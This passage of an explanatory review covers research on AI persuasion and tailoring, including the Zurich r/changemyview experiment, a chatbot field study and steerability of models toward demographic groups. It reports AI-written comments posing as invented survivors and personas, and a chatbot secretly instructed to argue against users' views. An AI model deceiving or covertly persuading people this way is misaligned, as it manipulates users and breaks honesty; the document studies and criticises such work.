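Compared with a photograph without text, addressing women directly reduced men's share of the audience by 8 percentage points, and contextual tailoring for young adults raised their share by 8 points. Part of either shift could come from adding any text at all. Comparing the two linguistic versions with each other avoids that problem. The audience was 64% male for the version addressed to men and 54% male for the version addressed to women.

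An advertiser can therefore reach more women by changing only the words, without selecting women as an audience. The method is unreliable, however. Two of the three versions written for older people reduced that group's share from 14% to about 8%. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system already rated the article a poor match for older users, and that the tailored text did not improve that rating and may have lowered it.

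The algorithm's role also makes the engagement results hard to interpret. Meta's testing tool does not truly randomize who sees each version, so, as with the 2017 Facebook campaigns, a difference in engagement may come from different audiences rather than the wording. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and present their figures as the results an advertiser would get, not as the effect of a message on a given reader.

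The experiment is at best indirect evidence about political messages. People can like a picture of a mountain trail without changing an opinion, and hostile comments count as engagement just as approving ones do. The engagement test had a total budget of €1,200, covered one article and defined audiences only by gender or age. A political advertisement tailored to party and age might do better or worse, and the platform might deliver it differently.

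### Comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply leads them to reconsider, even in part, they award it a "delta". In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), University of Zurich researchers summarize an experiment they ran on this forum between November 2024 and March 2025. They used their accounts to leave AI-written comments under 1,061 posts.

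The system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the others to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another language model had guessed these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
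- In the community-style condition, the comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For the first two conditions, the researchers used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. For every post, the system generated 16 drafts, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning draft for harmful content before one of the accounts posted it, with a delay of at least ten minutes.

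| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalization added 1.2 points. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the interval for that difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the experiment gives almost no evidence on whether the guessed attributes helped. The summary also reports no check of whether the guesses were accurate, so some personalized comments may have been tailored to the wrong attributes.

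Even correct attributes might have added little here, because the models in the generic condition could already respond to the person's own opinion and reasons, as could the UK chatbots without a profile.

The poor result for the community style resembles what Cima and colleagues found with replies to toxic comments, where further training on examples also made the model less effective. Imitating successful comments is apparently a poor way to write new ones, but the community-style comments also came from a single model instead of a mix of three, which may have affected the result.

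### What a delta measures

The AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, but this comparison was not randomized. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones by people who wrote a single draft. The AI system chose which posts to answer and selected the best of 16 drafts. Its comments also appeared early, although the researchers report that their results held after adjusting for timing. The generic condition earned deltas more often than about 98% of individual users with at least 30 comments. This comparison is fairer, though these users did not answer the same posts as the AI.

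A delta is also an imprecise measure of persuasion. The poster may award it for a small concession, or out of politeness in a forum where admitting error earns respect, and people whose views changed may not award one. The researchers did not ask people for their opinions before and after, so they could not tell how far those opinions moved or whether the change lasted. People who post on r/changemyview have also asked for counterarguments, so they are unusually receptive to them.

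Of the 1,061 posts, 583 had been deleted, so the researchers analyzed only the remaining 478. If the type of comment affected whether a post was deleted, the three conditions were no longer comparable. For example, a person embarrassed by a good counterargument might delete the post, which would remove a success from the data. The summary does not break down the deletions by condition.

Some comments also relied on invented experiences. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. A reader may give more weight to an argument from someone who claims personal experience of the issue. The delta rates therefore don't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the lies.

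### The complaint and the abandoned paper

The people in this experiment had not agreed to take part. The researchers notified the forum's moderators, who told its 3.8 million users about the experiment in late April 2025. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called it an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and 404 Media wrote that the company was making "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

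Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologized. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. An ethics commission at the university investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said it had no authority to block publication. It also considered the risks to users minimal and suppressing the results disproportionate, given their importance.

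Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected that view of the risks and called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The moderators had worked with researchers who asked first and were willing to do so again. They contrasted the Zurich team with OpenAI, which had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the discussions without experimenting on the forum's users.

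The researchers dropped the study after the backlash, according to a report by The Decoder cited in Linch's essay *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026).

The harm to participants is separate from the danger of the finding. It came from how the team ran the experiment, which would have been equally wrong if the AI comments had persuaded nobody. The team deceived people, guessed their ethnicity and politics without asking, and answered discussions of sexual violence with made-up testimony. They may also have damaged the forum, since its members can no longer assume that they are arguing with people.

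The finding is dangerous to the extent that it would help somebody manipulate others. The researchers used models that anyone could obtain, and profiling each reader brought no clear benefit. They report that no user ever raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. That may be the most useful fact for a manipulator, but forum moderators and platforms need to know it too. The objections that Retraction Watch reports concern consent, deception and trust, not misuse of the results.

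Withholding a paper can be a reasonable response to the harm, because researchers who publish an experiment run without consent have less reason to ask for consent next time. But withholding this one did not contain the finding. The researchers withdrew public access to their summary, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy and linked to it, and Linch still cited the 98th-percentile result in October 2026. The decision mainly deprived readers of details that a full paper should contain, such as how accurate the guessed attributes were.

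### Why elections show so little

The Zurich experiment and a fundraising test both suggest that AI can affect behavior as well as survey answers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, another version of the study with elite debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Linch points out that the sums were fractions of a pound.

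In a November blog post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has not had the visible effect on politics that its persuasiveness in experiments would suggest. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. If the advertisements had persuaded voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also notes that in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations using its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. He thinks this is because people in experiments volunteer their attention, while voters mostly don't.

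The election results are weaker evidence than they look because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A campaign may also use AI to make a video cheaply without making it more persuasive. Polls already count voters who changed their minds before the pollsters called, so only persuasion in the last days of the campaign would appear as a polling error. A four-point error could easily hide a half-point effect in the opposite direction.

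The evidence on influence operations covers only those that OpenAI caught, and OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, when models were less capable. Tadepalli adds that he sees many bots on social media but no sign that they change anyone's mind. The Reddit experiment is a good reason not to rely on that impression, since users awarded deltas to AI comments without suspecting that an AI wrote them.

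Low reply rates can also explain why strong persuasion in experiments has no visible effect in elections. Tadepalli mentions a campaign whose chatbot texted voters and got replies from 1.7% of them. If everyone who replied had moved by 9.4 points, the average in the UK experiments, the mean shift among everyone texted would have been 0.16 points, which is too small for any poll or election result to reveal.

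Two earlier essays reach similar conclusions with different emphasis. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argued in September that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. But he also cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. If that is right, the difficulty of getting attention limits the scale of AI persuasion but doesn't make it pointless. However, the estimate comes from survey experiments, and Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the same research found that traditional methods currently scale better.

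Linch thinks current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch also argues that the Zurich experiment was more realistic because it was unethical, since people who misuse AI will lie too. If so, experiments that forbid deception could understate the risk. The UK experiments give some reason to doubt this, because a model told to make up information did not become more persuasive. However, they did not test invented life stories, which are different from invented facts.

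### A chatbot that argued in passing

Eight days after Tadepalli's post, Velez and colleagues released the field experiment that comes closest to testing this explanation. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income whenever it fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

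The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues equate these effects to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month. The same chatbot users who were hardly affected by passing remarks changed their minds readily in a direct argument, so the large effects are not limited to people who take surveys on Prolific.

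Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for exposure raises the estimate to 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the arguments because of their assignment. Lack of exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold gap, and the message's weaker effect on people who received it accounts for a factor of five.

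Attention is scarce, as Tadepalli and Simon argue, but even a campaign that reached everybody with a brief remark would persuade far less than the laboratory results suggest. The passages mentioning basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the adjusted estimate was 0.14, but their own behavior put them in that group, so they may have differed from the others in further ways.

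The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. Users of the persuasive chatbot found it slightly more biased than users of the normal chatbot found theirs, and were less willing to recommend it.

The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, and they earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. The payments probably created more opportunities to persuade them than ordinary use would. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

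Their experiment tested persuasion but not demographic tailoring, because the chatbot chose its side according to the user's opinion but did not change its arguments to suit the user's age or party. Nobody appears to have run a randomized field experiment in 2025 or 2026 that compares tailored political messages written by AI with generic ones. Widmer (2024), in *Towards a Cheap Personalization of Political Messaging with Large Language Models?*, registered a plan to make that comparison, but in a survey of 5,000 people. The survey would measure some behavior as well as opinions, because participants would be able to solve counting puzzles to generate donations for or against the policy in the message.

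A field test of personalization would have to be very large. The UK experiments needed tens of thousands of conversations to measure its small benefit. If only one in ten recipients read a message, the average benefit across all recipients would be a tenth as large, and detecting it would take about a hundred times as many people.

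## How well models can be steered toward a demographic group

To tailor a message, a model has to predict what its readers believe and what might change their minds. One explanation the Oxford researchers gave for their null result was that GPT-4 got some groups' beliefs wrong. Studies of steerability test that possibility by measuring how closely a model's output can match a stated person, group or viewpoint on request. Most have the model answer survey questions as a member of the group.

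Persuading a demographic group takes a different ability from speaking as one of its members. A retired farmer can say what he thinks of fuel taxes without knowing which argument would sway other farmers, and a good speechwriter may persuade farmers without being able to write convincingly as one. Researchers have measured how well models speak as members of a group far more often than how well they persuade it.

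### How researchers steer a model and score the match

The simplest method is to describe the group in the prompt. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three formats: a survey question about a trait such as party affiliation, with the answer filled in; a short biographical statement; and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group, such as a Democrat. Some prompts also include evidence about the group's opinions. One method in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) added five other survey questions and the group's real answers to them.

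Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave models a group and a question, and trained them to assign each answer a probability close to the share of the group that chose it. If 40% of Southerners picked "somewhat likely", the model should give that answer a probability of 40%.

To score a model, researchers compare its probabilities for the possible answers with the group's answers in a real survey. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves along the answer scale. With N ordered answers, Santurkar and colleagues convert the distance into a score, which they average over all questions:

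Match = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

A score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. In this invented example, the model gets the group's average exactly right but loses its spread:

| Answer | Group | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly oppose | 40% | 0% |
| 2. Oppose | 10% | 50% |
| 3. Support | 10% | 50% |
| 4. Strongly support | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Reproducing the group's answers would require moving 40% of the model's probability one step down and another 40% one step up, so the distance is 0.8 and the match is 1 − 0.8/3, or about 0.73. A campaign that trusted this model would write for people with mild views, who make up only a fifth of the group.

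### Early simulated respondents

Argyle, Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University helped popularize simulated respondents, which are model answers that stand in for people's survey answers. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), they wrote a first-person backstory for each of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, covering attributes such as race, gender, age, church attendance, party and ideology. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for..." and compared its answer with the person's reported vote.

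| Share of votes GPT-3 got right | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The overall figures are impressive, particularly for the 2020 election, which took place after GPT-3's training data ended. But the backstories included party and ideology, which made the votes of strong partisans easy to predict. GPT-3 did worst on independents, who are often the voters a campaign most wants to persuade. In 2020, its predictions for them were barely better than chance.

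Argyle and colleagues also had GPT-3 list four words to describe each party's supporters. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people wrote. The researchers, who spent $29 on one of their simulations, proposed using simulated samples to try out question wording and plan studies before paying for human participants.

In the same paper, Argyle and colleagues warned that models this faithful, combined with other methods, could help someone "target human groups for misinformation, manipulation, fraud". They called for clear ethical standards and argued that open research would help people recognize and prevent abuse by private actors, who they thought would inevitably use these tools.

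Santurkar and colleagues judged the models' fidelity less favorably. They compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Without steering, every model's answers were further from the US population's than any of the 60 groups' answers were. All the models poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 or over and of widowed people.

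The researchers then steered the models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to the target group, but the models still matched some groups better than others. The scoring was also generous, because for every question it used whichever of the three prompt formats worked best, a choice users can't make without the survey answers.

Post-training seems to have made models worse at reproducing the disagreement within a group. text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Checking only the most common answer would miss this problem and make the model appear to represent Democrats very well.

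### Newer and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on survey data has brought the clearest improvement. Suh and colleagues trained four open models on 3,229 Pew questions, then tested them on Pew questions they had not seen and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over 22 groups for the largest model, Llama-3-70B; lower is better.

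| Source of the prediction | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer as if in the group | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Every answer equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt format | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The researchers first simply told Llama-3-70B to answer as if it belonged to the group, which is close to what a campaign worker might type. Its predictions were worse than assuming that every answer was equally popular. On the Pew questions, the best prompt closed 27% of the gap between that assumption and a second sample of real people, and fine-tuning closed 57%. The fine-tuned model's error was still three times as large as the difference between two samples of people.

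Post-training can reduce steerability, but the loss may be easy to reverse. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that already gave the answer favored by very liberal Democrats to 82% of political questions. After further training on only one group's answers, its steerability score on politics fell from 46% to 31%. Then training it only to recognize which answer matched which group raised the score to 66%, while the model's own answers stayed as one-sided as before. A model's default political lean is therefore a poor guide to which views it can express on request, and someone who can train the model further may be able to restore steerability that earlier training suppressed.

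Newer commercial models still lose variety. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without profiles of 1,000 real participants. The profiles covered age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. For five of the seven models, adding a profile raised the average correlation between the model's answers and each participant's own. GPT-5.1's correlation rose only from 0.58 to 0.61, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 0.34 to 0.61.

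The profiles also made the answers more typical of the group. For 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own were. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about half the time. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. By shuffling the group labels, they showed that for five models the effect depended on the person's actual demographics.

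But some pull toward the middle is good forecasting. A forecaster who knows only that someone is a 61-year-old European with a degree should guess near the middle of that group, because any other guess will be further off on average. The 80.8% rate therefore doesn't distinguish sensible caution from stereotyping. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, provides better evidence of stereotyping. When it was given a profile, its answers moved closer to the group's middle for 69.4% of people but became less accurate overall.

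Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the pull, to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. That model's answers became more varied, but they matched the individuals less accurately than the answers it gave with no information.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) also reports, from studies with 3,200 people, that four models misrepresented groups and understated the differences within them. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), two ways of generating simulated samples with GPT-5.4 still produced answers that differed meaningfully from those of human samples. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a similar failure in "digital twins", which are models set up to imitate particular people.

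How much a description helps also depends on the task. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. By contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a person's entire demographic identity in an ordinary prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. If the answers were 10 points off on average, they would change by under 0.2 points. Race had the weakest effect of any attribute.

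Some of this disagreement may come from researchers' choices of model, prompt and settings. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated the procedure of Argyle and colleagues to test whether such choices change the measured agreement between the simulation and people. Without a standard setup, a researcher can try several and report the one that makes the simulation look best.

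### How the wording changes with the audience

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) examined what models write when the audience's sex and age change. She had GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 write messages of about 50 words supporting fossil fuels or clean energy. In the main test, the prompt gave the audience's sex, age group and US region, and a theme such as patriotism or the economy. The three models wrote 1,320 messages in total.

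Messages for men and women differed most consistently in how certain they sounded. Islam counted the words expressing certainty (such as "will" and "must") and the hedges (such as "might" and "could") in each message, then scored it from −1 (only hedges) to +1 (only certainty words).

| Model | For women | For men | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | 0.0025 |
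| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.0035 |

All the averages are below zero, so hedges outweighed expressions of certainty in messages for both sexes, and by more in messages for women. Other differences were less consistent. Only GPT-4o used significantly more verbs of control and initiative in messages for men, and Mistral's messages for women contained more direct commands.

The vocabulary followed familiar stereotypes. The nouns that most distinguished GPT-4o's messages for men included "market", "adventure" and "innovator", and those for women included "comfort", "home" and "tradition". Age also affected word choice. In a smaller test without themes or regions, the odds that a word from Islam's age-related lists expressed warmth were about six times as high in GPT-4o's and Llama's messages for people over 65 as in those for other ages. Words about innovation and change were more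 typical of messages for the young. The test had only 16 messages per model, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

Some messages also gave different groups different reasons to act. Mistral wrote that clean energy would save older men cash for fishing trips, and that older women's grandchildren would be grateful. But in the main test the prompt fixed the theme, so the models mostly varied the appeal within it. Many messages named their audience, as in "Southwest sisters (25–44)". In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4 had instructions not to do this, and in the Meta test, addressing older people by age did poorly.

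Islam combined control verbs, certainty and commands into a "Persuasion Bias Index", on which GPT-4o and Llama scored significantly higher when writing for men. Despite its name, the index does not measure how persuasive the messages were, because nobody read them and reported an opinion. A confident command may persuade one person and irritate another. Islam acknowledges that the audit measured language and not changes in belief. The audit also had no messages for a general audience, so it cannot show whether the models made their appeals to women more tentative than usual or their appeals to men more assertive. It does show that these models change their writing when told a reader's sex or age, often in stereotyped ways.

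### Simulated voters as a test audience

Suh and colleagues propose using more steerable models to pilot surveys and to identify groups that a survey should sample more heavily, but not to replace participants. A more steerable model could also explain a benefits form to someone with little schooling, or show a planner how a proposal might look to an elderly widow, whose views current models tend not to reflect.

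But a campaign could use the same simulated widow to test an advertisement. *Readable, Faithful, Used* describes simulating group opinions as dual-use and also warns that somebody could manufacture public opinion that looks representative. Because the model in that study handled race worst, racial minorities would gain least from the good uses and be most likely to have false opinions attributed to them.

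Companies already have reason to try simulated audiences. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model describes its reaction to a product in its own words and software converts the text into a rating. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked the products by appeal about 90% as reliably as people do when they answer the same survey twice. Reactions to political messages are harder to simulate, because people are more likely to feel that their identity depends on their politics than on their choice of shampoo.

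The most relevant study is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which Luke Hewitt and Ashwini Ashokkumar circulated in 2024 and *Nature* later published. The researchers collected 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They gave GPT-4 the profiles of a representative sample of Americans and the text each experimental group had seen, and had it answer the survey questions. They then used the difference between its average answers under two conditions as the predicted effect. A campaign would pretest messages on simulated voters in the same way.

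The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. Memorization alone cannot explain this, because the correlation was also high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended. In a second collection of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), the correlation was lower but comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

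GPT-4 consistently overestimated how much people would respond, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an outside researcher at Queensland University of Technology. Doubling every effect leaves the ranking of messages unchanged, so a campaign could still use the predictions to pick the best message, but it would be misled about whether that message was worth paying for.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, also found simulated people easier to influence than real people. They gave 12 open models the demographics and personality scores of 341 real people. Those people had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The models generally changed their ratings more than the people had. In 11 of the 12 models, the changes followed other people's opinions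 more closely than human changes did, significantly so in eight. The models' first ratings were also inaccurate, with a correlation of at most 0.31 between a model's ratings and those of the people it imitated. These models saw ratings and not arguments, but a simulated electorate that moves too readily toward other people's opinions is a poor test of how a message would work on voters who rarely change their minds.

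Such errors may shrink as researchers train models on experiments as well as opinion polls. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 36% better.

Ashokkumar and colleagues studied potential misuse by surveying 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and by testing whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts that would reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model may refuse to write an anti-vaccine message but still help somebody pick the most effective one from an existing set. He argues that safeguards should therefore cover requests to rank, optimize or target harmful persuasion, as well as requests to write it. That could be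 difficult, because a health agency trying to find the most damaging rumor to rebut might make the same request.

### From steerability to persuasion

A model that accurately predicts a group's opinions may not be able to predict which messages will change them. Suppose that 30% of one group and 70% of another support a policy, and that message A adds 5 points of support in both groups while message B adds 3. Even exact predictions of the 30% and the 70% would be no reason to send the groups different messages, because message A is more effective in both. An opinion poll doesn't measure how the effects of messages differ between groups.

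Opinions can still provide clues about how to persuade a group. If a group opposes wind farms because of the noise, an argument about cheap electricity will probably not address its objection. However, most survey questions record people's positions, not their reasons, so a model could learn to reproduce every answer in a Pew survey without learning what keeps people from agreeing.

The success of Ashokkumar and colleagues is evidence that models can predict which messages work, but mainly on average across the population. This helps a campaign find a better generic message, which makes it harder for a tailored one to compete. Tailoring depends instead on messages affecting some readers differently from others, which experiments measure as an interaction between the message and a characteristic of the reader. Cui and colleagues, cited in *The AI interviewer*, tried to replicate 154 psychology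 experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to measure in people, so some of the original findings may have been wrong, and not all of them concerned demographic groups. Still, the result suggests that GPT-4 was worse at predicting the differences between readers that tailoring depends on than at predicting average effects.

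Exaggerated group differences could make this worse. A model that overstates how much older people care about tradition may write them a traditional message even if a different one would work better. The stereotyped vocabulary in Islam's audit shows that models adjust their writing to such assumptions, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions are wrong.

Models can also match one group's opinions best but predict another group's reactions more accurately. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's early models trained with human feedback reflected liberal opinions best, while Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted experimental effects somewhat more accurately for Republican samples. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they are only weak evidence that one ability is a poor guide to the other.

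In the persuasion experiments, GPT-4's tailored messages on NATO were less persuasive than its generic ones, even though the model evidently had useful information about the groups. Targeting worked best with the immigration videos, for which the researchers had measured people's reactions in a pretest instead of inferring them from opinions.

The argument is stronger for models trained on experimental data, because that data includes how people responded to different messages. If such a model learned to predict those responses separately for each group, a campaign could use it to choose or revise tailored messages without a large pretest. Kolluri and colleagues' results make this more plausible, but a better match across all participants could come entirely from better predictions of average effects, without better predictions of how groups differ.

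Researchers could test the link between steerability and persuasion directly by having one model write tailored and generic messages on the same issues, before and after training it to match group opinions, and then measuring readers' opinions. If training improved the tailored messages more than the generic ones, better steerability would have made tailoring more useful. None of the steerability studies described here made that comparison.

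## What researchers publish and what they hold back

Along with its results, a team that ran that comparison would have a model trained to match group opinions, software for writing tailored messages, and records of which messages changed people's minds. Other researchers could use these materials to check and extend the work, and campaigns or propagandists could use them to persuade voters. Researchers call such work dual-use because it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Oxford experiment, the UK chatbot experiments and the 2026 audit of messages for men and women differ in what they released.

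### Three release decisions

Hackenburg and Margetts described their application as a "potentially powerful AI microtargeting tool". They released the experimental data and printed the prompts in their paper, but they share the application's base code only with applicants approved case by case, an arrangement called gated release. They wanted researchers who study personalized AI persuasion to have the code, while minimizing the risk that others would use it for different purposes.

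Yet the same paper ends with a statement that all code, data and replication materials are publicly available. The two passages are compatible if "all code" means the scripts for the statistical analysis. Another researcher can use those scripts and the data to recalculate the reported effects. Repeating the experiment with new participants also requires software that puts each participant's answers into a prompt and displays the resulting message. A researcher would have to request the original application or build a new one.

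In the July 2025 preprint of the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues said that all code and replication materials were public. They repeated this in the manuscript that *Science* accepted, but specified that anyone can download aggregated data and the analysis code needed to reproduce the results. They withhold the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Neither statement mentions the models that the team trained to be more persuasive, so "all replication materials" may not include them.

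The team could not have posted the reward model, because it was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI keeps such models on its own servers. The fine-tuned Llama models did not have this restriction, because they started from open models that the team could modify and copy.

The privacy decision also has a security effect that the researchers do not discuss. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations and a record of how each one changed the participant's opinion. Someone with those records could train a similar model. Without them, an imitator would have to recruit tens of thousands of people to collect new data.

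Islam released her prompt templates, evaluation code and aggregate statistics, but no system for automated targeting. She cites the risk of misuse, and adds that her study describes what models write without trying to make it more persuasive. But there was little to hold back, because her prompts ask an ordinary commercial model for a short message to a stated group, and a programmer could easily run such a request for every group on a voter list.

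| Material | Oxford messages, 2024 | UK chatbots, 2025 | Message audit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Printed in the paper | Printed in the supplement | Templates released |
| Data | Public | Aggregated data public, conversations private | Aggregate statistics released |
| Analysis code | Public | Public | Public |
| Targeting software | Case by case | Not specified | None released |
| Models trained to persuade | None made | Not mentioned | None made |

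### What happened with GPT-2

AI researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That February, OpenAI delayed releasing the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) for the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It published the model in steps over time, an approach known as staged release, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually warns its maker before telling the public.

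*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts how OpenAI's critics borrowed from computer security too. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the one month common for software flaws. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that they posed dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the models to guard against those dangers.

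A University of Washington team designed a model, Grover, to write fake news. They published the code and dataset at once, but for several months they gave the larger versions' weights only to researchers who asked by email, before releasing them to everyone. They reasoned that malicious actors could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to know what it could do.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with computer security holds. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and an automatic update then removes it from millions of machines. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys in 2003, the only complete protection was to replace the whole system of locks. Burglars and building managers could learn the same thing from the publication, but the managers had to spend far more to act on it.

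Political persuasion is more like the locks than the software, because nobody can send voters an update that protects them from a misleading argument. The warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested removed at most about a third of the advantage of personality-matched advertisements. Publishing a persuasion method can still help defenders, but Socher's argument depends on defenders being able to turn what they learn into protection.

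The Brown replication also proves less than its makers intended, because it showed only that people with their training could rebuild GPT-2. Delaying release can still keep a tool from would-be propagandists with less skill, at least for a while.

### The argument for withholding

The argument for holding back a particular item rests on four premises:

- the item adds to what campaigns or propagandists can already do;
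- they would use it;
- withholding would keep it from them;
- the loss to science and defense would be smaller than the harm avoided.

All four have to hold. If H is the harm that would follow if somebody used the item, u the probability that they would use it after publication, k the probability that withholding would stop them, and L the loss to science and defense, then

Net benefit of withholding = H × u × k − L

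Suppose a campaign has a 50% chance of using a program if it is published, and withholding the program has a 20% chance of preventing that use. Withholding then avoids, on average, a tenth of the harm the campaign's use would cause, and a modest loss to research could outweigh that benefit. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the decision to publish depends on them as well as on whether the tool is "potentially dangerous".

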